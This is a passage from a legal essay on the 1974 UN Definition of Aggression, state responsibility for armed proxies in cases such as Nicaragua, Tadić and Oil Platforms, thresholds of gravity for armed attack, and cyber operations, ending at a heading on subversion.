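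All of Article 3 is "subject to and in accordance with" Article 2. In the 1973 draft, the listed acts "shall constitute" aggression. The final text uses the weaker "qualify as", a change that Madagascar and Romania both regretted. Britain regarded the acts as only typical examples, which became aggression only if the Security Council determined that they were. Acts on the list therefore count as aggression less automatically than those on the 1933 list.

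Article 4 makes the list open-ended by allowing the Council to determine that other acts are also aggression. Article 2 allows it to decide that a listed act is not aggression.

### Invited troops who refuse to leave

To see how these four articles work together, suppose a state invites 2,000 foreign soldiers for a joint exercise, under an agreement that ends on 30 June. In July the soldiers are still in their barracks. The host asks them to leave and their government refuses, but nobody has fired a shot.

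Article 1 requires a use of armed force. Clause (e) of Article 3 applies to troops stationed in another country by agreement, and it covers "any extension of their presence" after the agreement ends. The drafters therefore counted staying on as a use of force, even if the soldiers remain in their barracks. The clause came from the six Powers. Critics objected in 1970 that a dispute over foreign troops was a matter for the two states concerned and no serious danger to peace. The six Powers answered that troops who refuse to leave when asked are occupying the country.

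Article 2 then makes the visiting state the presumed aggressor, since it was the first to use force and the host no longer consents. If the visiting state shows that its transport aircraft broke down and that its forces left a week later, the Council could decide that the matter is too minor to justify a finding of aggression. The visiting state might also say that its forces stayed only to protect its citizens from riots. Japan would let the Council consider this purpose, but Mexico would not. If a permanent member vetoes any decision, Romania would still consider the visiting state the presumed aggressor, while the United States would hold that there has been no finding against it.

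They might also produce a letter from the host's deposed president extending their stay. The final text refers only to "the agreement of the receiving State" and does not specify who can give it. The 1933 convention had left the same gap. Soviet proposals of the 1950s had dealt with the point, and in 1970 a delegate suggested that the permission should have to come from the host's constitutional authorities.

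Suppose instead that the soldiers go home on time, but their government leaves armed private guards in control of the airfield. The guards are not part of its armed forces, so clause (e) does not apply, and as long as they attack nobody, clause (g) does not either. The Council could still determine under Article 4 that this was aggression.

### Articles 5 to 8: excuses, consequences and exceptions

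Article 5 begins by stating that no political, economic, military or other consideration may justify aggression. An agreed note links this to the principle that no state may intervene in another's affairs for any reason. Romania saw the rule as an essential safeguard because it stopped an attacker from citing the victim's internal or foreign policy as a justification.

The 1974 ban on justifying aggression is weaker than the 1933 version, which ruled out any justification for the five acts it listed. The 1974 text rules out justifications only for aggression, and the Security Council decides whether an act is aggression after weighing all the relevant circumstances. A government can therefore accept the ban in full and still argue that, in the circumstances, its invasion was not aggression. Britain's delegate conceded that the paragraph was "perhaps only a truism".

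The article also sets out the consequences of aggression. The 1973 draft had left a blank in place of the crime. The final text confines the crime to a war of aggression, while aggression in general "gives rise to international responsibility". Britain thought international law had gone no further than this. The Soviet Union, Mexico and Yugoslavia saw no good reason for the distinction, and Yugoslavia complained that one could read the paragraph, absurdly, as meaning that a war of aggression creates no responsibility. Spain noted that nobody had defined a war of aggression.

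Under the last paragraph of Article 5, states may not recognise as lawful any territory or special advantage gained by aggression. Egypt wanted the paragraph to cover gains made by any threat or use of force. The committee left the article as it was and added a note that the article does not weaken the existing law against acquiring territory by threats or force.

Article 6 is a saving clause, which says that nothing in the definition enlarges or reduces the scope of the UN Charter, including its provisions on when force is lawful. This let the committee avoid settling questions of self-defence, proportionality and the powers of regional organisations. States repeated their earlier positions in the closing statements. Yugoslavia recognised only two lawful uses of force, self-defence under Article 51 and action authorised by the UN. Colombia argued that regional bodies could also determine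 that aggression had occurred and decide on measures against it.

The saving clause in Article 7 protects the right to self-determination of peoples forcibly deprived of it, particularly those under "colonial and racist régimes", and their right to struggle for it and receive support. The 1973 draft had mentioned peoples "using force", but the final text uses "struggle", which Egypt and Yugoslavia took to include armed struggle and Canada took to mean peaceful struggle.

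Article 8 requires readers to interpret each provision in the context of the others. Colombia had asked for such a rule. The rule favours states that want a flexible definition, because readers must take account of the qualifications in Article 2 when they interpret the list in Article 3.

### Was an ambiguous text worth having?

Delegates disagreed about the legal weight of the definition they had adopted. Colombia said it would regard the definition as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that no treaty may depart from it. Britain considered it valuable guidance to the Security Council, "no less and no more", which left the Council's discretion untouched.

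The best-known critic was Julius Stone, a Sydney law professor who had examined the UN's search for a definition in a 1958 book. *Hopes and Loopholes in the 1974 Definition of Aggression* (Stone, 1977) opens with the Soviet claim that the text had deprived potential aggressors of "juridical loopholes and pretexts" and a Senegalese delegate's prediction that no loopholes would remain, both of which Stone disputed.

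The text supports Stone's reading. Under Article 2, force creates a presumption of aggression only if it contravenes the Charter, and Article 6 does not change what contravenes the Charter. A government that claims self-defence can therefore make the same argument after 1974 as before. French and Yugoslav delegates had complained about this wording even as they accepted the text, so Stone's reading was hardly uncharitable.

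Ferencz defended the definition while granting most of the criticism. *Aggression Defined by Consensus* calls its language "exquisitely ambiguous", so that every side could read it to its own advantage, and the result "little more than a sieve". But Ferencz blamed the states more than the drafting, because they had refused to create any effective system for settling their disputes by compulsory judgment. The definition still expressed a desire for peace under law, and *The United Nations Consensus Definition Of Aggression* describes it as one contribution to a gradual movement of states towards a more secure world.

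Bengt Broms of Finland, who had chaired the final negotiations, was more optimistic. Speaking for a small neutral country, he told the committee that the text took account of small and medium-sized states as well as the great powers, and that it would contribute greatly to a more rational and peaceful order.

Stone is more convincing about the wording, but the definition's defenders have a point that a stricter text was not on offer. In 1970 some delegates had warned that if the six Powers voted against a definition, it could not count as a statement of existing law. A majority could have adopted the thirteen-Power draft, but two permanent members of the Council would have rejected it from the start. Whether consensus justified a less strict text depends on what one wanted the definition for. Wilmshurst writes that the Council has rarely if ever used it as the guide it was meant to be. However,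 the negotiators who later drafted a crime of aggression for the International Criminal Court used it as one of their main sources.

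## When is a state responsible for armed bands and proxies?

Under clause (g) of Article 3 of the 1974 Definition, a state can commit aggression by "sending" armed bands or by its "substantial involvement therein". The clause does not specify how much help counts as involvement, or when a band's own crimes become the crimes of the state behind it. The second question is one of attribution, the legal test for treating the acts of a person or group as acts of a state.

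### How "supporting" became "sending"

The six Powers had wanted the definition to cover organising and supporting armed bands, and *A Proposed Definition of Aggression* describes two compromises that negotiators considered in 1972. Under one, the victim would have had a right of self-defence against indirect force on the scale of a full military assault. Against lesser subversion, the victim could have taken "all reasonable and adequate steps" to protect itself, but could not have used self-defence against the sponsor. In the other, the six Powers offered to copy two paragraphs from the Friendly Relations Declaration, which forbids organising armed bands for incursions and helping in another state's civil strife. The Soviet delegation objected that this might force the Security Council to call a mere breach of the peace aggression.

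The final text kept only "sending". In closing statements that the UN General Assembly published in 1974, France concluded that a state that organises or prepares armed bands does not commit aggression until it sends them. Organising them is still unlawful under the Friendly Relations Declaration, so the narrower wording affected only whether the conduct is called aggression.

The phrase "substantial involvement therein" restores some of what the negotiators had cut. Indonesia thought "substantial" superfluous, since the whole definition dealt with substantial acts. Canada considered the distinction between direct and indirect aggression artificial, because what mattered was whether enough armed force had been used and whether it was attributable to a state. It is unclear whether "therein" refers to sending the band or to the fighting. On the first reading, the state must have helped to dispatch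 the band, while on the second, a state that plans and supplies the raids of a band it never sent could also be an aggressor.

### The contras and the mined harbours

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua after the fall of President Anastasio Somoza. The United States first gave the new government economic aid, then stopped in early 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. The United States began to support the contras, Nicaraguan rebels who operated along the borders with Honduras and Costa Rica. Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984, leading to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), still the leading judgment on proxy war. After losing its challenge to the Court's jurisdiction, the United States took no further part, so the judges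 had to work largely from Nicaragua's witnesses, American public records and press reports.

Small bands of Somoza's former soldiers had been raiding Nicaragua before any American help arrived. According to press articles that the Court cited, the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983, once American money was available. Congress openly allowed up to $24 million for the operations in the 1984 financial year, then restricted aid to humanitarian assistance from October 1984. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, the main contra group. American advisers had also supplied intelligence and helped plan some of its operations.

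The CIA ran other operations itself. In early 1984 people it paid laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports under the supervision of American agents, and the United States gave international shipping no official warning. Latin Americans working for the agency also attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base, using speedboats and a "mother ship" it provided. Their attack on the port of Corinto in October 1983 destroyed five oil storage tanks and forced many residents to leave. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, said the CIA had told the group to claim responsibility for such raids, though the Court thought this was probably hearsay.

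### Were the contras' acts American acts?

The Court attributed the mining and most of the port attacks to the United States because US agents had taken part in planning, directing and supporting them. It did not attribute two other attacks to the United States because it had no evidence that Americans or people in their pay were involved.

Nicaragua also accused the contras of murder, torture and kidnapping, and argued that the United States was responsible because the contras were an American mercenary army with no real autonomy. The Court considered two ways in which these acts could be attributed to the United States.

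The first was to treat the contras as equivalent to an organ of the American state, which would have made the United States responsible for everything they did. This required a very high degree of dependence and control. Chamorro said that the CIA had chosen or approved the FDN's leaders, and the Court accepted that for a time the contras could not have carried out their most significant operations without American support. But armed opposition had existed before that support began, and the contras kept fighting after military aid stopped. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that every contra offensive had followed new American funding. The Court replied that the contras may have had to wait for the money, but that the timing did not prove the United States had planned each offensive.

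The other way was to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the alleged crimes took place. Financing, training and supplying the contras, selecting their targets and even planning their whole operation did not by themselves meet this test, because the contras could still have committed the crimes without American direction. The Court therefore held the contras, rather than the United States, responsible for the contras' breaches of the laws of war. It held the United States responsible for its own acts, which included distributing a manual that advised the contras to "neutralize" judges, police officers and state security officials. The Court found that the manual encouraged breaches of the laws of war.

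The effective-control test protects a state from liability for crimes it did not direct. It also gives sponsors a reason to leave the details to their proxies, and victims seldom have access to the orders that would prove control.

### Is arming rebels an armed attack?

A separate question is whether a state commits an armed attack by arming rebels. In the Nicaragua case, this question arose mainly about Nicaragua's own conduct, because the United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. A state may use force to defend another only in response to an armed attack, so the Court had to decide whether Nicaragua had attacked El Salvador by helping to arm guerrillas there.

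The evidence of an arms flow was mixed. David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst who testified for Nicaragua, conceded under questioning that the Nicaraguan government had probably been involved in supplying arms in late 1980 and early 1981, but said that American intelligence detected none while he worked at the agency from March 1981 to April 1983. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in May 1983 that arms were passing through Nicaragua and that the government permitted and helped this. The Court concluded that arms had flowed intermittently through Nicaragua until early 1981. It was not satisfied that the flow continued on any significant scale after that, or that the government was responsible for it at any time. It reasoned that if the United States, with all its surveillance, could not stop the traffic, one could hardly expect Nicaragua to do better along remote jungle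 borders.

The Court then held that the arms flow would not have been an armed attack even at its peak, and even if the Nicaraguan government had been behind it. It accepted that clause (g) reflects customary law, and used it to define an armed attack by proxy. Sending armed bands can be an armed attack if their operation has the scale and effects of one by regular troops. Providing rebels with "weapons or logistical or other support" is not an armed attack, though it may be a threat or use of force, or an unlawful intervention. The judgment thus distinguishes four kinds of help:

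- Sending bands to carry out sufficiently grave attacks is an armed attack.
- Arming and training rebels is a threat or use of force, but not an armed attack.
- Merely giving rebels money is intervention, but not a use of force.
- Giving strictly humanitarian aid is lawful if it goes to everyone in need, and not only to the rebels.

By this reasoning, the United States violated the ban on force by arming and training the contras, but could not have justified its own use of force by showing that Nicaragua armed the Salvadoran guerrillas. At most, El Salvador could have taken proportionate countermeasures. The Court found other weaknesses in the American defence. El Salvador did not publicly declare itself the victim of an armed attack, or ask for help on that basis, until August 1984. The American campaign also began months after the Salvadoran army repelled the guerrillas' main offensive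 in January 1981.

The Court rejected the plea of self-defence by twelve votes to three, with Judges Oda, Schwebel and Jennings dissenting. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought the evidence that Nicaragua had helped the guerrillas was much stronger than the majority did. He argued that arming, training and supplying them, and giving them a command base, amounted to "substantial involvement" under clause (g), and warned that the majority had offered "a prescription for overthrow of weaker governments" by predatory ones.

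Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, agreed that providing arms is not an armed attack by itself, but thought it "going much too far" to say the same of arms combined with logistical and other support. He also worried that if the Court defined armed attack too narrowly, a state could suffer serious force with no right to fight back and no one to come to its aid. The UN Charter's drafters had expected the Security Council to protect states with its own forces, but it never acquired them.

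Jennings's legal objection is harder to answer than Schwebel's because it does not depend on accepting Schwebel's view of the facts. The majority quoted the words "substantial involvement" and then excluded arms and logistics without explaining what the words still covered. But governments often arm rebels, usually in secret. Under a broader reading, each shipment might have given a state grounds for war on evidence that nobody else could check.

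### Overall control

In 1999, the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the effective-control test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb tried for crimes against non-Serb civilians in Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international war, but the Yugoslav army had officially withdrawn from Bosnia that May. The judges therefore had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army was still fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

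The tribunal's appeal judges thought the test should depend on the kind of group. For a private individual or a loose crowd, they required specific instructions from the state, or its approval afterwards. For an organised force with a chain of command, "overall control" was enough. This means that the state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the force's military actions, in addition to financing, training and equipping it, but need not order each operation. The judges reasoned that a state should not escape responsibility by acting through an army that can give its own orders. They found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army and that the war was therefore still international.

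The International Court of Justice replied in 2007, in its judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court kept its two tests from the Nicaragua case. It found that the Bosnian Serb army had received much support from Belgrade but was not completely dependent on it, and that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed the massacre or had effective control of the operation. The Court accepted that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, but said that as a test of state responsibility it stretched the connection between a state and the acts of others "almost to breaking point".

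The Court did not attribute the genocide to Serbia, but it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent it, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and did not use it. A state that sponsors an armed group can therefore be responsible for failing to prevent the group's crimes even if nobody can prove it controlled the group, but only where the law imposes a duty to prevent them. Antonio Cassese, one of the appeal judges in the Tadić case, later complained that the Court had followed its own earlier judgment without showing that state practice supported it. His criticism has some merit, but the Court was right that whether a war is international is a different question from whether a state is responsible for its allies' crimes. A foreign state can be involved deeply enough to make a war international without having ordered every crime its allies commit.

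### Attacks from a state that did not send them

In 2005 the International Court of Justice considered both sides' use of proxies in a war between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Ugandan troops had occupied parts of eastern Congo, and Uganda had trained and armed a Congolese rebel movement led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. The Court did not attribute the rebels' acts to Uganda, because it had no proof that Uganda created the movement or controlled how Bemba used the help it gave him. But it found that Uganda's training and military support breached the ban on the use of force and the duty of non-intervention.

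Uganda claimed self-defence against other rebels, who had attacked it from Congolese territory. As Wilmshurst notes, the Court referred to clause (g) here too. It found that Congo had not sent these rebels and that their attacks were not attributable to Congo, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. The Court declined to say whether a state may ever defend itself against large-scale attacks by a group acting alone. Judges Kooijmans and Simma thought the Court should have answered this question, and that a state attacked in this way should not lose its right of self-defence merely because no other state was behind the attacks.

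Some governments had already acted on that view. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council affirmed the right of self-defence in general terms, and the United States invaded Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers had sheltered al-Qaeda. In September 2014 the United States defended its air strikes on the Islamic State group in Syria by telling the UN that Syria was "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory. Australia, Canada and Turkey made similar arguments the following year.

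The "unwilling or unable" doctrine avoids the problem of attribution. A government that had done all it could against an armed band was not an aggressor under the armed-bands clause of 1933, but under this doctrine it may still have to accept foreign air strikes on its territory, even though it has broken no rule. Supporters argue that the victim should not have to wait for a weak neighbour to regain control of its borders. Mexico and other critics object that the attacking state decides for itself whether its neighbour is unable to act, and that Article 51 mentions no such test. Few states have clearly endorsed the doctrine, so it is premature to call it settled law.

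### Eastern Ukraine and Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder, and found that Russia had overall control of the separatist "Donetsk People's Republic" from mid-May 2014. The court used the overall control test from the Tadić case to decide that the war was international. The International Court of Justice had earlier thought the test might be suitable for that purpose.

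The European Court of Human Rights, which considered Russia's own responsibility, also uses the term "effective control", but usually means control over territory, either through the state's own troops or through a local administration that depends on its support. A state with such control must protect human rights there, and the court does not require proof that it directed each act of the local authorities. In its July 2025 judgment in the case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands, the court held Russia responsible for the acts of the separatists as well as its own forces, so it did not need to determine who had fired the missile. It also found widespread killings, torture and other abuses in Ukraine from May 2014 to September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

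The judgment is a considerable success for victims of a proxy war, but it applies human rights law and does not find that Russia committed aggression. The council of the UN's civil aviation agency also found against Russia over MH17 in May 2025, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September.

In March 2025 Sudan brought a more typical proxy case to the International Court of Justice. It sued the United Arab Emirates for complicity in genocide, accusing it of arming the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army. The Emirates denied this. In May the court removed the case from its list without ruling on the facts, because the Emirates had never accepted its jurisdiction over disputes under the Genocide Convention.

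### One proxy war under seven tests

Suppose a militia of 6,000 men is fighting the government of Southland. Neighbouring Northland pays and arms the men and trains them in camps on its own territory, but it did not create the militia. Northland's officers help plan the campaign, though none of its troops cross into Southland. The militia captures a province and shoots 200 prisoners. Nobody can show that Northland ordered the shootings.

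| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | Is the militia in effect part of the Northland state? | No, if it could keep fighting without Northland |
| Effective control | Did Northland direct or control the operation in which the prisoners died? | Not proved |
| Overall control | Does Northland help to plan the militia's campaign as well as supply it? | Yes, so the war is international. On the reasoning in the Tadić case, the shootings are also attributable to Northland |
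| Control of territory | Does the militia hold the province only because of Northland's support? | If so, Northland is responsible for the shootings under European human rights law, provided that it is a party to the Convention |
| Clause (g) | Did Northland send the militia, or was it substantially involved? | It did not send the militia. Whether planning is enough is disputed |
| Ban on the use of force | Did Northland arm and train the militia? | Yes, so it has broken the ban |
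| "Unwilling or unable" | Is Northland failing to stop armed attacks from its territory? | Yes, if the militia attacks from the camps. Supporters of the doctrine would let Southland strike them |

Small changes in the facts would alter these results. If Northland had recruited the men at home and sent them over the border to seize the province, clause (g) would clearly apply and Southland could defend itself against Northland. If Northland had given only money, it would have intervened unlawfully but not used force. If a Northland colonel had commanded the operation in which the prisoners died, the shootings could be attributable to Northland even under the effective-control test, which gives Northland a legal reason to keep its officers out of command.

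## How serious must a use of force be before it counts?

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only "the most grave forms" of force are armed attacks. Less serious force still breaks the ban on force, but the victim state may not respond with force in self-defence. Arming rebels falls into this less serious category, and a state's use of its own soldiers can too.

The victim can still protest, claim compensation, go to the Security Council, or take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the attacker. Ruys (2014), in *The True Meaning of Force*, notes that the International Law Commission, an arbitral tribunal and most legal writers think countermeasures may not include force. The International Court of Justice went less far in 1986, ruling out force by the victim's allies but declining to decide what the victim itself may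 do.

In *Plugging the Gap*, Zweifach compares this to a kingdom where victims of minor assaults may complain, threaten to sue or call the police, who usually stay away. Most victims must either put up with the assaults or break the law themselves.

### The scale-and-effects test

The Court's test in the Nicaragua case, which it framed for armed bands, uses an operation's "scale and effects" to distinguish an armed attack from "a mere frontier incident". Scale seems to mean the number of troops and the weapons they use, and effects the deaths, damage and lost territory. The Court gave no figures, so the test is a standard whose content comes from later cases. A state's reasons may matter too, because the Court said it knew too little about the circumstances and "possible motivations" of Nicaraguan raids into Honduras and Costa Rica to classify them.

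### The tanker, the frigate and the oil platforms

During the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, both sides endangered neutral shipping in the Persian Gulf. According to the American Society of International Law, Iran was reportedly responsible for more than a third of about 550 attacks. The US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of them, the *Sea Isle City*, off Kuwait and injured six of the crew. Three days later American destroyers wrecked an Iranian oil platform after warning its staff to leave, then attacked a second platform as a "target of opportunity".

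In April 1988 the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. Four days later the United States attacked two more groups of platforms in a larger operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates.

Iran sued, and the United States pleaded self-defence. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected the plea, largely for lack of proof. The United States had no fragments of the missile, and the judges found its satellite images unclear. A Kuwaiti officer described the missile's flight path, but only ten years later, and the Arabic version of his statement left out the direction. Other mines found near the frigate had serial numbers matching Iranian ones. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", because Iraq had also laid mines.

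The Court then assumed that Iran was behind all the incidents of 1987, and still found no armed attack. It reasoned that a missile fired from over 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at a particular ship, and that nobody had shown the mines were meant for American vessels. This part of the judgment is less persuasive, because a government that mines a busy shipping lane knows it will hit ships, and the damage is the same whichever flag they fly.

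The Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, so one incident may be enough. But even if Iran had laid the mine, the American strikes in 1988 were disproportionate, since the mine had damaged the ship but killed nobody. The strikes were also unnecessary. Although the United States had often complained to Iran about mines, there was no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms.

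Iran won no compensation either. The Court could apply only a 1955 treaty protecting trade between the two countries, and it found that the attacks had not interrupted that trade.

### Eight deaths near Badme

Two years later, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered a border clash in its *Partial Award, Jus Ad Bellum* (2005), which concerns how the war between the two countries began. Eritrea and Ethiopia had agreed in December 2000 to set up the commission to decide claims arising from the war. In early May 1998, patrols clashed near Badme, a town on an unmarked stretch of the border. Eritrea said that Ethiopian militia had killed eight of its soldiers on 6 and 7 May. At about 5.30 a.m. on 12 May, at least two Eritrean brigades with tanks and artillery attacked Badme and other places defended only by militia and some police.

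Eritrea argued before the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, on the last day of the hearing, that it had acted in self-defence. The Commission replied that local clashes between small infantry units, "even those involving the loss of life", are not an armed attack, so it did not need to decide who had fired first or on whose territory. Those facts would have been crucial under the 1933 definition of aggression. The Commission also noted that Eritrea had never reported its action to the Security Council as self-defence.

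Eritrea could not rely on its claim to the land either, because Ethiopia had been administering Badme peacefully. The Commission observed that border disputes are so common that an exception for them would leave "a large and dangerous hole" in the ban on force.

Opinio Juris' *Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission Finds Eritrean Liability for Start of Conflict* (2005), a comment on a legal blog, suggests that the threshold may extend the idea of proportionality, since some skirmishes are too minor to call for any response beyond the fighting itself. This is probably the most sensible reading of the award, and it means that a patrol under fire may shoot back but its government may not send two brigades five days later.

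The award still fits awkwardly with the Oil Platforms judgment, under which damage to a warship might count as an armed attack even though nobody died. The difference may be that a mine in a shipping lane is laid deliberately, whereas patrols on an unmarked border can easily run into each other by accident.

### The American view that there is no gap

The United States does not accept a threshold of seriousness for self-defence. In a 2012 speech Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, restated the long-held US position that the right of self-defence potentially applies to any illegal use of force. On this view, even a small attack may justify force in self-defence, but the size of the attack limits the size of the response.

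William Taft, who had represented the United States in the Oil Platforms case, defended this position in 2004. He argued that a threshold encourages governments to mount a series of attacks just below it. He also thought that a victim forced to wait for a serious attack would respond with more force. Judge Jennings had raised a related worry in the Nicaragua case.

Defenders of the threshold worry about escalation. Border shootings are frequent and confused, and a government may not know for days whether the other side's commander acted on orders. If any shot could justify self-defence, it could also draw the victim's allies into the conflict.

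The two views differ less in practice than this suggests. Eritrea would also have lost under the American view, because an invasion is not a proportionate response to a clash between patrols. In Oil Platforms, the Court also found the American strikes unnecessary, a finding that did not depend on the threshold.

The views differ when the reply is small. Suppose a coastal battery fires on a patrol boat and wounds two sailors. Many lawyers would let the boat fire back. Ruys classes this as an "on-the-spot reaction", a limited form of self-defence by the people under attack or others nearby. Now suppose the boat escapes, and aircraft destroy the battery the next day. The American view could allow this if it is necessary to prevent further attacks. The threshold rules it out unless the original shelling was an armed attack. The threshold is useful here because a delayed strike is hard to tell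 from a reprisal, and the Friendly Relations Declaration forbids armed reprisals.

### Can small attacks add up?

A state may also argue that several small attacks together amount to an armed attack. Lawyers call this the accumulation of events. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States said that a pattern of Iranian force "added to the gravity of the specific attacks".

The International Court of Justice found that the incidents were not an armed attack "even taken cumulatively". In the Nicaragua case, it had also considered whether the raids on Honduras and Costa Rica amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". It did not find in either case that small attacks had added up to an armed attack, but it would have had little reason to consider this if they never could.

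Counting small attacks together is appealing because a government that sends twenty men over the border every week for a year may do more harm than one that sends five hundred once. If each raid were judged alone, the raids could continue indefinitely without giving the neighbour a right of self-defence. But somebody has to decide which incidents belong together, and a government that wants a war can always find old ones to include. Force used after the raids have stopped also looks more like punishment than defence.

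Each incident also needs proof. In the Oil Platforms case, one ship on the American list was American-owned but did not fly the American flag, so an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States. The judges also found no persuasive evidence that Iranians had fired on American helicopters. After discounting these incidents, the judges had little left to consider cumulatively.

### Is there a minimum for force itself?

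Lawyers also disagree about whether some acts are too minor to violate Article 2(4). O'Connell (2014) argues in *The True Meaning of Force* that other legal principles govern minor force. An EU-backed inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia took a similar view, and gave the abduction or targeted killing of one person as examples of incidents below the minimum.

Ruys thinks Article 2(4) sets no minimum, though he accepts that applying it to a bar fight between British and American soldiers would be absurd. One of his two main reasons is that if small attacks did not count as force, governments could excuse them as countermeasures. O'Connell had suggested that seizing a suspect abroad could be a lawful countermeasure if the host state failed to try or extradite him. Ruys objects that the Security Council treated Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960 as a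 breach of the UN Charter.

Ruys also relies on what states and the Security Council have done. In 1988 Israeli commandos killed the Palestinian leader Khalil al-Wazir and three other people in Tunis. The Council condemned this as "aggression" against Tunisia in a resolution that referred to Article 2(4). Ruys concedes that governments have often protested about small incidents without mentioning the article. He gives these omissions less weight, since a government may simply want to avoid a quarrel.

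Another approach is to treat gravity as one factor among several, alongside physical effects, purpose and target. This helps with cases such as Sweden's use of depth charges in 1982 to force a submarine in its waters to the surface. The explosives were powerful, but the purpose was limited. But a government cannot easily predict the result of weighing so many factors.

A minimum level of severity would narrow the gap, but only by exempting some small attacks from the ban on force. Ruys has the stronger argument here, because a state can treat a breach as minor while still recognizing it as a use of force.

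### Where an act of aggression fits

Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition, the first use of force is presumed to be aggression, even if it is small. The Security Council may set that presumption aside for lack of "sufficient gravity", but it does not have to. An act of aggression is therefore not necessarily the gravest of the three categories, although the Definition's preamble calls aggression "the most serious and dangerous form of the illegal use of force".

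Practice is also inconsistent. The Security Council described the killing of four people in Tunis as aggression. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that Uganda's invasion of Congo was a grave breach of the ban on force, but did not call it aggression, although Congo had asked it to. Judge Simma objected that if any military activity before the Court had ever deserved to be called aggression, Uganda's did. Convicting a leader requires a manifest violation of the UN Charter, which is a separate and stricter threshold.

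The table assumes that the state responsible has no legal excuse and that the facts are proven.

| Incident | Use of force? | Armed attack? | Act of aggression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier fires one shot over the border and hits nobody | Yes for Ruys, no for O'Connell | No | Presumed if it is force, but the Council could find it too minor |
| Invited troops stay in their barracks after their agreement ends | Yes, as the drafters saw it in 1974 | Probably not | Presumed, under clause (e) |
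| One patrol attacks another on a disputed border and kills eight soldiers | Yes, on most views | No, on the reasoning in the Badme award | Presumed, but the Council could find it too minor |
| Commandos kill four people in a foreign capital | Yes for Ruys, though others exclude targeted killings | Unclear | Yes, as the Council found in 1988 |
| A mine cripples a foreign warship | Yes | Possibly | Presumed, under clause (d) |
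| Two brigades with tanks seize a town | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the American view, every "yes" in the second column could also permit self-defence, within the limits of necessity and proportion.

### Cyber operations

Many governments apply the scale-and-effects test to cyber operations by comparing their results with those of ordinary weapons. In his 2012 speech, Koh gave the examples of hackers causing a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, or crashing aircraft by disabling air traffic control. Few dispute that such operations would count as force.

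Governments are less sure whether cyber operations that cause no physical damage count as force. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating such an operation as force, for instance if hackers penetrated military systems to weaken its defences. The Netherlands said the same year that an operation with very serious financial or economic effects might qualify, and in 2021 Norway gave the example of malicious software that cripples a country's banks.

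These positions are hard to reconcile with the UN Charter's history. Its drafters chose not to include economic force in Article 2(4), so an embargo that ruins a country's banks is not a use of force. If a computer virus that ruins them is a use of force, the difference must lie in the means, which is breaking into another state's computers. A test based on scale and effects does not explain why the means should matter.

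Recent incidents have mostly stayed well below Koh's examples:

- In 2022 Albania blamed Iran for an attack that shut down government websites and services. It broke off diplomatic relations, but did not use force.
- In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.
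- In December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty Polish wind and solar farms and tried to disrupt a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. Power and heat stayed on. Poland's computer emergency team compared the attack to arson.

The Polish case comes closest to force because it damaged equipment, but it would probably not be an armed attack. The effects of an intrusion also depend heavily on luck and location. The Norwegian one could have killed people if it had happened above a town.

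Campaigns of small cyber intrusions have also revived the argument about whether minor attacks can be counted together. France accepted in 2019 that cyber attacks may together amount to an armed attack if they are coordinated and come from the same source. NATO's members declared in 2021 that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might in some circumstances amount to one. A government that relied on this in court would have to show who was behind enough of the intrusions. Investigators often identify hackers by code they have used before, but that may not be enough, since matching serial numbers on the mines were not enough in the Oil Platforms case.

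## Do subversion and hostile propaganda count as aggression?

Under the 1974 Definition, a government that urges its neighbour's people to revolt has not committed aggression, because aggression requires armed force. Yet in the early 1950s many states considered subversion at least as dangerous as invasion, and several wanted the definition to include it. They never resolved the difficulty that if hostile propaganda counted as aggression, a state targeted by it could claim the right to respond with armed force.

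### Radio propaganda, the Nuremberg verdicts and two UN resolutions

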